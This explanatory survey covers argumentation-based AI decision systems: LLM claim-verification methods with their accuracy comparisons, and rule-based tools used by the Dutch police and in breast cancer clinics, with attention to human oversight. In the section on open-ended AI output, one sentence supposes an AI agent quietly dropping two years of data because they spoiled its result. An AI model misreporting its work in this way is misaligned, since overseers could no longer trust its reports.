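Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims came from existing question sets on common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical board exams. Seven models, all now old and weak, judged all three sets, and GPT-4o judged only the medical claims, which makes 22 pairings of a model with a set. The table averages the published accuracies over these pairings. The starting score is the claim's own base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate.

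| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67.3% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 66.4% |
| Ask the model to reason step by step | 68.9% |
| ArgLLMs, neutral starting score, depth 1 | 61.0% |
| ArgLLMs, neutral starting score, depth 2 | 62.2% |
| ArgLLMs, estimated starting score, depth 1 | 66.7% |
| ArgLLMs, estimated starting score, depth 2 | 66.0% |

With an estimated starting score, ArgLLMs were about as accurate as asking the model directly and slightly less accurate than step-by-step reasoning. Some version of ArgLLMs had the highest accuracy in 6 of the 22 pairings, although there were four versions and only three simpler methods. The results for GPT-4o, the strongest model, don't suggest that better models benefit more. It judged 85% of the medical claims correctly when asked directly and at most 83% with ArgLLMs.

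### Adding documents and more models

ArgLLMs rely on what the model learned in training. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from retrieved documents instead. A language model labels each passage by whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant, then marks which relevant passages support or contradict one another. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and quadratic energy determines the claim's final strength.

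The method was tested on health claims, with Wikipedia as the source, and on claims by US presidential candidates, with Reddit discussions as the source. With ten passages per claim, GPT-4.1 mini scored 89.8% on the health claims, compared with 83.8% without documents, and 80.4% on the political claims, compared with 72.5%. Two older models gained between 1.2 and 4.2 points.

ArgRAG's lead over other retrieval methods was much larger, up to 23 points, but those methods were weak baselines because they nearly always did worse than the same model without documents. Part of the lead may also come from ArgRAG's fallback, in which the model answers without the passages if it labels them all irrelevant, and not from the argumentation.

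*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merges arguments from three small open models into one tree and uses GPT-4o mini to score them. It was tested on the same kinds of claims that Freedman and colleagues used. The most informative comparison is with GPT-4o mini answering alone. At depth 2, MArgE was 3.5 percentage points more accurate on misconceptions (83.7% against 80.2%) and 1.0 point more accurate on multi-step reasoning, but 2.7 points less accurate on medicine.

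MArgE also did better than most debates between two of the small models with GPT-4o mini as judge. The debate results depended heavily on which model defended the true answer. When Llama and Phi debated misconceptions, the judge was right 82–84% of the time if Llama defended it and 59–68% if Phi did. An overseer doesn't know which debater has the true answer, so the 74% average over these assignments is a fairer measure of debate than the best result.

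*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) moved from true-or-false claims to multiple-choice questions. Three copies of GPT-4o mini act as experts, propose answers and argue about them. The system discards arguments worded too much like earlier ones, which limits the benefit of repetition. DF-QuAD then picks the strongest answer. A separate judging step can overrule the result but rarely changed the accuracy by more than half a point. The table compares ARGORA with the best of four simpler ways of using the same model, including majority votes over three attempts.

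| Benchmark | Questions | Best simpler method | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 500 | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8% | 56.4% |

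Most of these differences amount to only a few questions. The loss on GPQA Diamond is one question, while the gain on TruthfulQA is 28. To see how the arguments changed answers when the experts disagreed, Jin and colleagues also compared the answer with the highest base score to the answer with the highest final strength. On six of the seven benchmarks, the arguments corrected more answers than they made wrong.

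In one case study, ARGORA, running on a model with 14 billion parameters, correctly identified a report of a ransomware attack as fabricated, while Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as real. The test used only that report, so a system that labelled every report fake would also have passed.

In *Retrieval and Argumentation Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) similarly combine several agents' graphs to predict future events. Forecasting is a good test because a model can't have memorised the outcome of something that hasn't happened yet, whereas the answers to old exam questions may well be in its training data.

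### A comparison on 2,186 debate questions

The tests so far used models from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared several methods using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They asked 2,186 true-or-false questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions, after removing any text that revealed the outcome.

Their own method for debates, Qnt-Arg, creates an agent for each speaker that reads what the speaker said and writes an argument for or against the proposed outcome from that speaker's point of view. At depth 2, the agents also support and attack one another's arguments. The starting score comes from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

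| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 74.4% |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75.6% |
| Majority vote over five answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model asked directly | 77.0% |
| ArgLLMs, depth 1 | 65.7% |
| ArgLLMs, depth 2 | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 1 | 78.3% |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 78.4% |

ArgLLMs lowered the model's accuracy by nine or ten points. That probably overstates the problem, because Han and colleagues gave ArgLLMs a neutral starting score, which had also been the weaker option in the original tests.

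Qnt-Arg beat the decision model by 1.4 points, or 31 questions out of 2,186. Twenty-two of those 31 came from 500 questions about US Supreme Court cases, on which a simple majority vote scored 83.6% and Qnt-Arg 81.0%. Qnt-Arg and the decision model had identical accuracy on Wikipedia discussions and on a set of Oxford-style debates.

The graph was most useful when the decision model was unsure. When that model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The published percentages imply about 1,270 questions in this group. On the remaining 900 or so, Qnt-Arg must have gained a net 39 correct answers, an improvement of about four percentage points. It might be sensible to consult the graph only in uncertain cases, but the system's designers would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

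### Who won and who was right

None of the six debate collections records which side was right. One records whether a reply in an online forum changed the mind of the person who started the discussion. In the Oxford-style debates, the winner is the side that gained more audience support. Two other collections record which side won a debate. Of the last two, one records whether the Supreme Court found for the petitioner, and the other records what Wikipedia's editors did with a disputed article.

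This makes the results hard to apply to oversight, because a system that predicts who will win should give a lot of weight to false but persuasive arguments, which a system meant to find the truth should ignore.

In one published example, a debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, support for the motion rose by 19 points. The decision model had given this outcome a probability of 0.385. Qnt-Arg raised it to 0.526, which was enough for a correct prediction. The increase depended on two generated arguments, which questioned whether the other side's emotional anecdotes proved anything and whether they would convert undecided voters. The second point is a good reason to expect the audience to shift towards the motion, but it has no bearing on whether athletes should be allowed to take drugs.

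The tests of ArgLLMs, ArgRAG, MArgE and ARGORA are more relevant in this respect because they used claims and questions with correct answers.

### Fact-checking with a grounded extension

Another way to use the graph is to tell a language model which evidence survives and then let the model answer. ArgCheck, presented at a 2026 conference, ranks the sources by priority and then uses the grounded extension to determine which evidence survives. Han and colleagues did not include ArgCheck in their comparison, but the later steps of their method, Qlt-Arg, are similar, so Qlt-Arg's results are the closest available evidence on this approach.

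In one example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's esophagus. According to an article's headline, it did, but the article's text describes a tear caused by vomiting. Qlt-Arg gives the text a higher credibility score (0.62) than the headline (0.40), so the text attacks the headline and the grounded extension leaves the headline out. The model then correctly answers no, whereas it had answered yes when given the same passages without the scores or extension.

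The table shows results on three sets of claims, with ten retrieved items for each claim. "Filtered" means the system uses Qlt-Arg only when the grounded extension leaves something out, and otherwise gives the language model the evidence in the ordinary way.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without evidence | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Language model with evidence | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
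| Decision model with evidence | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG scored 3.5 to 15.7 points lower than the same model given the same evidence on all three datasets. In the 2025 tests, it had beaten every retrieval method. Those tests used different datasets, but a likely reason for the change is that newer models handle noisy documents much better, so a simple labelling scheme adds less.

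Qlt-Arg's accuracy gains are small and vary by dataset. The grounded extension also kept all the evidence for most claims: 73% in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. For those claims, the only information the semantics gave the model was that every item was acceptable.

Han and colleagues introduced the filter for this reason, but it removed most of the benefit on CONFACT. Qlt-Arg beat ordinary retrieval by 2.1 points without the filter and by only 0.2 points with it. Nearly all the improvement must therefore have come from claims for which the extension left nothing out, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the semantics were selecting the good evidence.

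The tests of the separate parts on CONFACT are equally puzzling. Showing the model only the credibility scores raised accuracy by 0.3 points, and showing it only which items were in the extension lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Showing it both produced the full gain of 2.1 points. The set has about 600 claims, so differences this small could easily be noise.

### The effect of the starting score

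The starting score has a large effect in every study that varied it. In the original ArgLLMs results, replacing a neutral score with the model's own estimate raised average accuracy by 5.7 points at depth 1 and 3.8 at depth 2. But the model's confidence score without any arguments was right 66.4% of the time. Adding arguments made almost no difference on average, with accuracy at 66.7% at depth 1 and 66.0% at depth 2.

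The effect was even larger in MArgE, where Ng and colleagues found that letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments brought an average gain of 13.3 points. GPT-4o mini judged these claims much better than the small models that wrote the arguments did. When the claim started with a neutral score, MArgE's accuracy on misconceptions was at most 71.5%, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o mini alone.

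For Qnt-Arg, a neutral starting score reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 74.7%. Accuracy was 75.3% when the language model's own estimate replaced the decision model's.

Given these results, an overseer can use a neutral starting score to make the verdict depend entirely on arguments that people can read and contest, but the system will be less accurate. An estimated score recovers the accuracy, but the verdict then also depends on that estimate, which the graph doesn't explain.

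### The effect of the arguments and their scores

Better arguments improve accuracy. With a neutral starting score and a single score for each argument, Qnt-Arg reached 72.4% at depth 2, compared with 64.6% for ArgLLMs under the same conditions. The main remaining difference is that Qnt-Arg bases its arguments on what each speaker said, whereas ArgLLMs prompt the model for one argument on each side, and models may seldom use the option to decline.

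The scoring method also affects accuracy. Giving the arrow its own weight, which separates an argument's validity from its relevance, raised Qnt-Arg's accuracy by 2.4 points when the starting score was neutral and by 1.7 points when it came from the decision model. Without this separation, Qnt-Arg scored 76.7%, slightly below the decision model alone.

Most systems get base scores by asking a language model for a number. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared this with three more elaborate methods: semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ. Each of these has the model write ten versions of an argument and treats disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. Asking for a number was the best method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and graph settings, and was never significantly worse than the best.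 LUQ was best in 10. The models were small, and Zhou and colleagues ran each combination only once.

This may be partly because varied answers are a poor sign that a model is uncertain when its task is to argue. A model could give ten different good reasons for a true claim. The raw outputs of the elaborate methods also had to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1, which Zhou and colleagues think probably made them less accurate.

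The results also show that an estimated starting score can hide bad argument scores. Eccentricity's average accuracy was about chance (50.8%) with a neutral starting score but rose to 64.4% with an estimated one, even though the argument scores were still nearly worthless. Anyone who tests a way of scoring arguments should therefore also report its accuracy with a neutral starting score.

Retrieval systems can also use the score that a search program gives each passage as its base score. Zhu and colleagues found that this worked less well than giving every passage 0.5, presumably because a passage can match a claim closely and still be wrong. *ART (2026)* has a model compare the arguments under a claim in a pairwise tournament instead of rating them, and the results determine the claim's strength.

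### The effect of the semantics

The choice between gradual semantics made little difference to accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found only minor differences between quadratic energy, DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics. Jin and colleagues report that picking the best semantics for each benchmark would have improved ARGORA by up to 2.8 points, but making that choice requires already knowing the answers. Two semantics can be equally accurate overall and still give different results in an individual case, as happened with the loan.

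Replies to objections made little difference either. At depth 1, the graph is only a weighted list of points for and against the claim. Depth 2 includes replies to those points, which are the main thing formal argumentation adds to such a list. For Qnt-Arg, the second level produced two more correct answers out of 2,186. In MArgE, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with a neutral starting score and raised it by 0.9 with an estimated one. However, these graphs are shallow and models wrote the replies on request, so the results provide little evidence about long disputes in which a late reply decides the outcome.

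There is better evidence that a fixed rule helps combine the arguments once they exist. Han and colleagues gave the language model the same inputs as Qnt-Arg's formula, including the arguments, arrows, scores, weights, and the decision model's starting score. This version, Graph-Judge, was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the formula. A judge that saw only the text of the arguments was right 73.9% of the time, and a simple vote among the speakers' agents was right 71.8% of the time.

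Graph-Judge also did worse than the decision model alone (77.0%), even though it was given that model's probability, so on these questions the language model would have done better by relying only on that probability.

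## Uses in policing, medicine, law and intelligence analysis

The systems in those accuracy tests used language models to write the arguments. In an older approach, people write the arguments or rules by hand for one narrow task. Some systems built this way have advised real users. The best documented is a tool on the Dutch police website for people who think an online seller has cheated them.

| System | Task | Who wrote the rules | Status |
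|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud intake | Advise buyers whether to report a seller | Researchers with police experts and prosecutors | Deployed since 2019 |
| Web shop classifier | Advise police analysts whether a shop is fraudulent | Researchers, who also used analysts' past decisions | Implemented at the Dutch police |
| TADS | Advise breast clinics on tests and referrals | Researchers working from published guidelines | Simulated cases only, 2006 |
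| MATE | Support breast cancer team meetings | Researchers in consultation with the hospital's team | In routine use at one hospital in 2012 |

### A fraud report from text to advice

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about online sellers who fail to deliver. Whether a case is fraud depends on Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which covers false contact details, deceptive tricks and accumulated lies. The old web form left out many of the relevant facts, so analysts had to contact complainants again. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes the system that now collects these facts at the start. By 2024, people had used it more than 300,000 times. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, was last changed in November 2025 and lists it as in use.

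The system works in five steps:

1. **Read the complaint.** The buyer describes what happened in their own words. Fixed text patterns pick out facts such as "the buyer paid", and the buyer corrects any mistakes on the next screen.
2. **Build the arguments.** The facts become premises that nobody can attack. The system applies 43 defeasible rules to them and computes the grounded extension.
3. **Check for stability.** The system checks whether any answer the buyer could still give would change the status of any of seven possible outcomes. These include accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert and treating the matter as a civil case.
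4. **Ask a question.** If an answer could still make a difference, the system asks the relevant question with the highest priority and returns to the second step.
5. **Give advice.** Otherwise, it tells the buyer what to do and why.

One of Odekerken's fictitious complaints comes from a buyer who ordered a PlayStation, waited two weeks and received nothing. The buyer doesn't mention paying. Under a simplified version of the rules, a case is fraud if the buyer paid, received nothing and fell for a deceptive trick. A fake track-and-trace code or a fake payment counts as a deceptive trick.

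Three facts are still open: whether the buyer paid, whether the tracking code was fake and whether there was a fake payment. Each could end up true, false or unknown, which gives 27 possible outcomes. Five of them contain an argument for fraud and the other 22 do not, so the system has to continue.

The system first asks whether the buyer paid. If not, none of the nine remaining outcomes supports fraud, and the system can stop without asking about tricks. If the buyer paid, it asks about the tracking code. If the code was fake, all three remaining outcomes support fraud, and the system can stop. If the code was genuine, the system still has to ask about a fake payment.

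Counterarguments can make more questions necessary. In another simplified example, Odekerken and colleagues include the rule that a shop registered with a trustmark company usually doesn't deceive its customers. A fake tracking code is then no longer enough to establish fraud. If the shop were registered, the arguments for and against deception would attack each other, and grounded semantics would leave the claim of fraud undecided. The system would therefore have to ask about the trustmark before it could stop asking questions.

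### When no further answer matters

Let $K$ be the facts known so far and $Q$ the set of facts the system can ask about, together with their negations. A possible outcome $t$ is stable if

$$\text{status}_{K'}(t) = \text{status}_K(t) \quad \text{for every consistent } K' \text{ with } K \subseteq K' \subseteq K \cup Q.$$

$t$ keeps its status whatever the buyer says later. A question is relevant if its answer can help produce a stable result.

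The obvious way to check stability is to try every $K'$. The police system's questions can cover 15 facts, which would give $3^{15} = 14{,}348{,}907$ combinations at the start. Excluding impossible combinations, such as a buyer who never ordered a package but received a fake proof of delivery, leaves 5,443,200.

The police instead use a faster, approximate method, which took 1.7 milliseconds on average in a test on 160,000 sets of facts. Any result it labels stable is stable, but it may miss that a result has become stable, and the buyer then has to answer an unnecessary question. Odekerken and colleagues have since developed exact algorithms for both stability and relevance that are fast enough for live use. Finding the relevant questions is the harder problem, since it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level above stability in the polynomial hierarchy.

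"Stable" means that no answer about the facts on the list can change the advice, although other information still might. Odekerken mentions that analysts sometimes disagree with the system's advice because the police have since investigated the web shop, following other people's complaints. The buyer could not have supplied that information.

In the loan dispute, a system could have classified the result as stable based on a fraudulent call if its list of questions had omitted "Did the call come from the employer's number?"

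### How well the police system works

Human analysts typically assess complaints without relying on the system's advice, and they agree with it in around 85% of cases. This agreement is more informative than it would be if the analysts had been shown the advice and asked whether it looked right.

However, the figure covers only submitted complaints. It leaves out people who followed advice not to report, so it would hardly reflect a bad rule that discouraged real victims. The figure also needs a baseline. If analysts accept 85% of the complaints they receive, a system that told everybody to report would agree with them 85% of the time.

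Users rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average in a poll that appeared immediately afterwards. According to the Algorithm Register, the research organisation TNO also studied whether people could understand and use the tool, and the police followed its recommendations on language and design.

A mistake in the advice does limited damage, because buyers can ignore it and the police process every report regardless. The main danger is that a victim believes mistaken advice not to report and doesn't file one. Odekerken's team therefore took particular care to explain that advice. They worked out the smallest sets of facts that make rejection stable and wrote an explanation for each by hand, which was feasible because there were relatively few. An early experiment by Nieuwenhuizen suggests that explanations with reasons can increase people's trust in the system, but it did not establish whether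 such explanations help people notice bad advice.

### The cost of writing rules by hand

Developing the system took several years, even though its 43 rules use only 30 basic statements and their negations. The rules for fraud were fairly easy to write because the law already defines it. Counterarguments were harder, since experts without a background in logic couldn't easily foresee how an attack would affect the rest of the graph.

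For completed fraud, a buyer must have waited at least five days after the promised delivery date, and not having waited is a reason to reject the complaint. When the police extended the system to attempted fraud, where the buyer realises in time and doesn't pay, the experts found it hard to say whether not having waited should also be a reason to reject the complaint. The answer determines which argument the objection should attack. To help with such choices, the developers built a display that showed the effect of adding or removing a fact. They also gave the experts sample sets of facts and asked whether each was fraud or needed more information.

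The researchers had tried machine learning first. They lacked good training data because busy analysts had often not asked all the relevant questions, which was the problem the system was meant to solve. The resulting advice was also hard to explain. These trials took place around 2017, so they do not show what current language models could do with the same complaints.

Each new task needs its own rules. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes a second police tool that was still being designed and would help officers choose between similar crime types. Odekerken would like police experts to extend such rules themselves but expects them to find this difficult without better software.

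### Reasoning from earlier cases

No legal rule defines a fraudulent web shop, so police analysts judge shops from experience. Odekerken combines rules with Horty's formal model of legal precedent to classify them. Under this model, a new case must have the same outcome as an earlier case if it supports that outcome at least as strongly. The first two shops below are Odekerken's examples, and the third shows where the method gives no answer.

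| Shop | Terms and conditions | Safe payment | Complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | Yes | Some | Fraudulent (an analyst's decision) |
| Y | No | No | Many | Fraudulent, because it is at least as bad as X in every respect |
| Z | Yes | No | Many | Undecided, because it is better than X in one respect |

Given a web address, the classifier downloads the shop's pages, extracts features and gets further information from outside organisations. Argumentation rules then determine which factors count for or against the shop, and the precedents determine the advice.

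An analyst can correct the result by challenging the argument behind it. Suppose the program detects a trustmark logo and finds that the shop isn't registered with the trustmark company, so its rules imply that the logo is fake. If the analyst sees that the image isn't a trustmark logo, that observation defeats the argument. The classifier also lists missing information that would change its advice. In one example, a shop seems honest, but the advice would change if a test payment went to a foreign bank account.

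Precedents can expose inconsistent decisions. If an analyst called shop Y honest after calling X fraudulent, the two decisions would conflict, and a program can detect this quickly. But following precedent also spreads early mistakes. If X was an honest shop with a delivery problem, every shop that looks at least as bad gets the same wrong verdict until somebody corrects the precedent. A court can also point to a difference that nobody had recorded, which would require a new column in the table.

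The consequences are more serious here than for the fraud intake system, because when the police classify a shop as fraudulent, they have it taken offline. Odekerken therefore requires an analyst to check every piece of the classifier's advice, and warns that analysts may come to rely on it too much. The thesis reports no accuracy figures for the classifier. Its rules are also not public, and *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) uses an altered version of the system as its example because the real one could not be published. A shop owner would therefore have little information with which to contest the reasoning.

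### Breast cancer clinics and team meetings

The clearest experimental result comes from medicine, where Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, tested TADS, a system for clinics that examine patients with possible breast cancer. TADS covers four decisions: the patient's genetic risk, which scans to order, how to take a biopsy, and whether to refer, follow up or discharge the patient.

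The researchers turned published guidelines into 125 arguments and facts, and four senior consultants reviewed them. For each decision, clinicians saw green ticks beside recommended options and red crosses beside the others. They could open the reasons for and against each option, with links to the evidence, and could override any recommendation. The paper names no acceptability semantics and describes no attacks between arguments, so each option has only a single layer of reasons for and against it.

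Twenty-four practising clinicians each worked through five simulated patient cases with this help and five without it. The researchers adapted the cases from real ones and balanced their order and difficulty. The table shows how many of the 120 cases in each condition included at least one decision that departed from the guidelines.

| Type of departure | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
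| Any | 60 | 16 |
| Could have harmed the patient | 16 | 1 |
| Could have caused harm, and the patient was discharged | 10 | 1 |

This is a large effect, but TADS matched the expert panel on every decision in every test case, and the researchers scored the clinicians against the panel's recommendations. Anyone who always clicked the green tick would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore shows that clinicians do better when they receive correct advice and mostly follow it, but it could not test whether they would have caught a mistake in the advice.

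The study also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the ticks, because no group saw the ticks without the reasons and the paper doesn't report how often clinicians opened the reasons. Ordinary decision support often helps too. Patkar and colleagues cite a review in which 23 of 37 studies of disease management systems found an improvement.

The same research programme later produced MATE, which supports the meetings where specialists agree on a breast cancer patient's treatment. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* says that MATE compares a patient's data, including other illnesses, with guidelines and offers suggestions with links to the evidence. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues (2012) audited it at the Royal Free Hospital in London in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings*. In a sample of 984, MATE's recommendations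 followed the guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the team's. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials.

Since MATE's recommendations come from guidelines, the 97% figure is mostly evidence that the software works as intended. The team may have had good reasons, such as a patient's wishes, for some of its departures. The result on clinical trials is more useful, because finding eligible patients is tedious and a busy team can easily neglect it. The audit did not measure whether patients lived longer or felt better.

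MATE was in routine use at the hospital in 2012, but it is unclear whether it still is. Its lead developer, Vivek Patkar, was working at the company Deontics when he co-wrote *Breast Cancer Decision Support* (Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues, 2024). In the subtitle, he and his colleagues ask whether the move from expert systems to machine learning has discarded the good along with the bad.

### Intelligence analysis

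Unlike fraud victims, who can answer a list of questions, crime and intelligence analysts often have to work out which questions to ask. Van den Braak (2010), in *Sensemaking software for crime analysis*, set out to help Dutch crime analysts, whose job includes criticising ongoing investigations. The aim was to prevent miscarriages of justice caused by tunnel vision, groupthink and confirmation bias. Groenewald (2023), in *Reasoning in Criminal Intelligence Analysis through an Argumentation Theory-Based Framework*, studied how criminal intelligence analysts reason and proposed a framework for software to support them. Both are doctoral theses, and neither has a record of public use like the fraud system's.

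Drawing a graph doesn't by itself prevent tunnel vision, because a team that has investigated only one suspect may have no arguments about anyone else to put in it. The software could prompt analysts for other explanations. But there is no complete list of facts to ask about, so it could never report, as the police system does, that the conclusion was stable.

### From fixed questions to open-ended AI output

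The police and clinic systems handle the same few decisions repeatedly. Their designers could list the relevant facts in advance, and those facts rarely change meaning between cases. The buyer can also answer "Did you pay?" with confidence.

An AI agent that writes a research paper offers none of these advantages. The decisive objection to the paper might be that the agent dropped two years of data because they spoiled the result. Nobody is likely to have written a rule for that omission, and the next paper will have a different flaw. Lengthening the list of askable facts helps only up to a point. Thirty facts would allow $3^{30}$ combinations, or about 200 trillion. Algorithms can avoid trying them all, but people still have to think of the facts and decide what each one attacks.

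The approach is better suited to routine decisions within an AI system's work. For example, a company whose agent handles refunds could write its refund policy as rules and require the agent to collect facts until the result is stable. A language model could extract the facts from customers' messages more flexibly than fixed text patterns do, and could also draft the rules, much as ArgEval's model drafts general arguments from medical guidelines. This would make the rules less work to write, but experts would still have to check how they interact, which was the difficult part for the police.

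Rules also need updating, and a result can be stable even when it rests on an outdated rule. The police had to revise their rules to include attempted fraud, and Patkar and colleagues (2006) note that keeping clinical guidelines up to date is a recognised problem.

### Contested decisions and caught errors

These evaluations measured agreement with analysts, compliance with guidelines, and users' satisfaction or trust. None showed people successfully contesting a wrong decision, or overseers catching more of a system's errors because they could see its arguments. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which contestability affected how fair people thought an AI system was, but a system can seem fair without correcting its mistakes.

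The clinic experiment comes closest, since clinicians made far fewer errors with support. But those errors were the clinicians' own, and the system prevented them by giving correct recommendations. A follow-up study could plant mistakes in a fifth of the recommendations and compare clinicians who saw only the ticks and crosses with clinicians who also had to read the reasons. If the reasons help with oversight, the second group should reject more of the bad recommendations without rejecting more of the good ones.

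The Dutch police may be able to count some of the system's mistakes without a new experiment. Some buyers presumably report a seller after the system has advised them not to, and analysts assess those reports like any others. If the police keep a record of the advice, they could publish how many of these reports turned out to involve fraud, and so how often people were right to overrule the system. To find the victims who wrongly accepted the advice, the police would also have to contact a sample of people who never filed a report.
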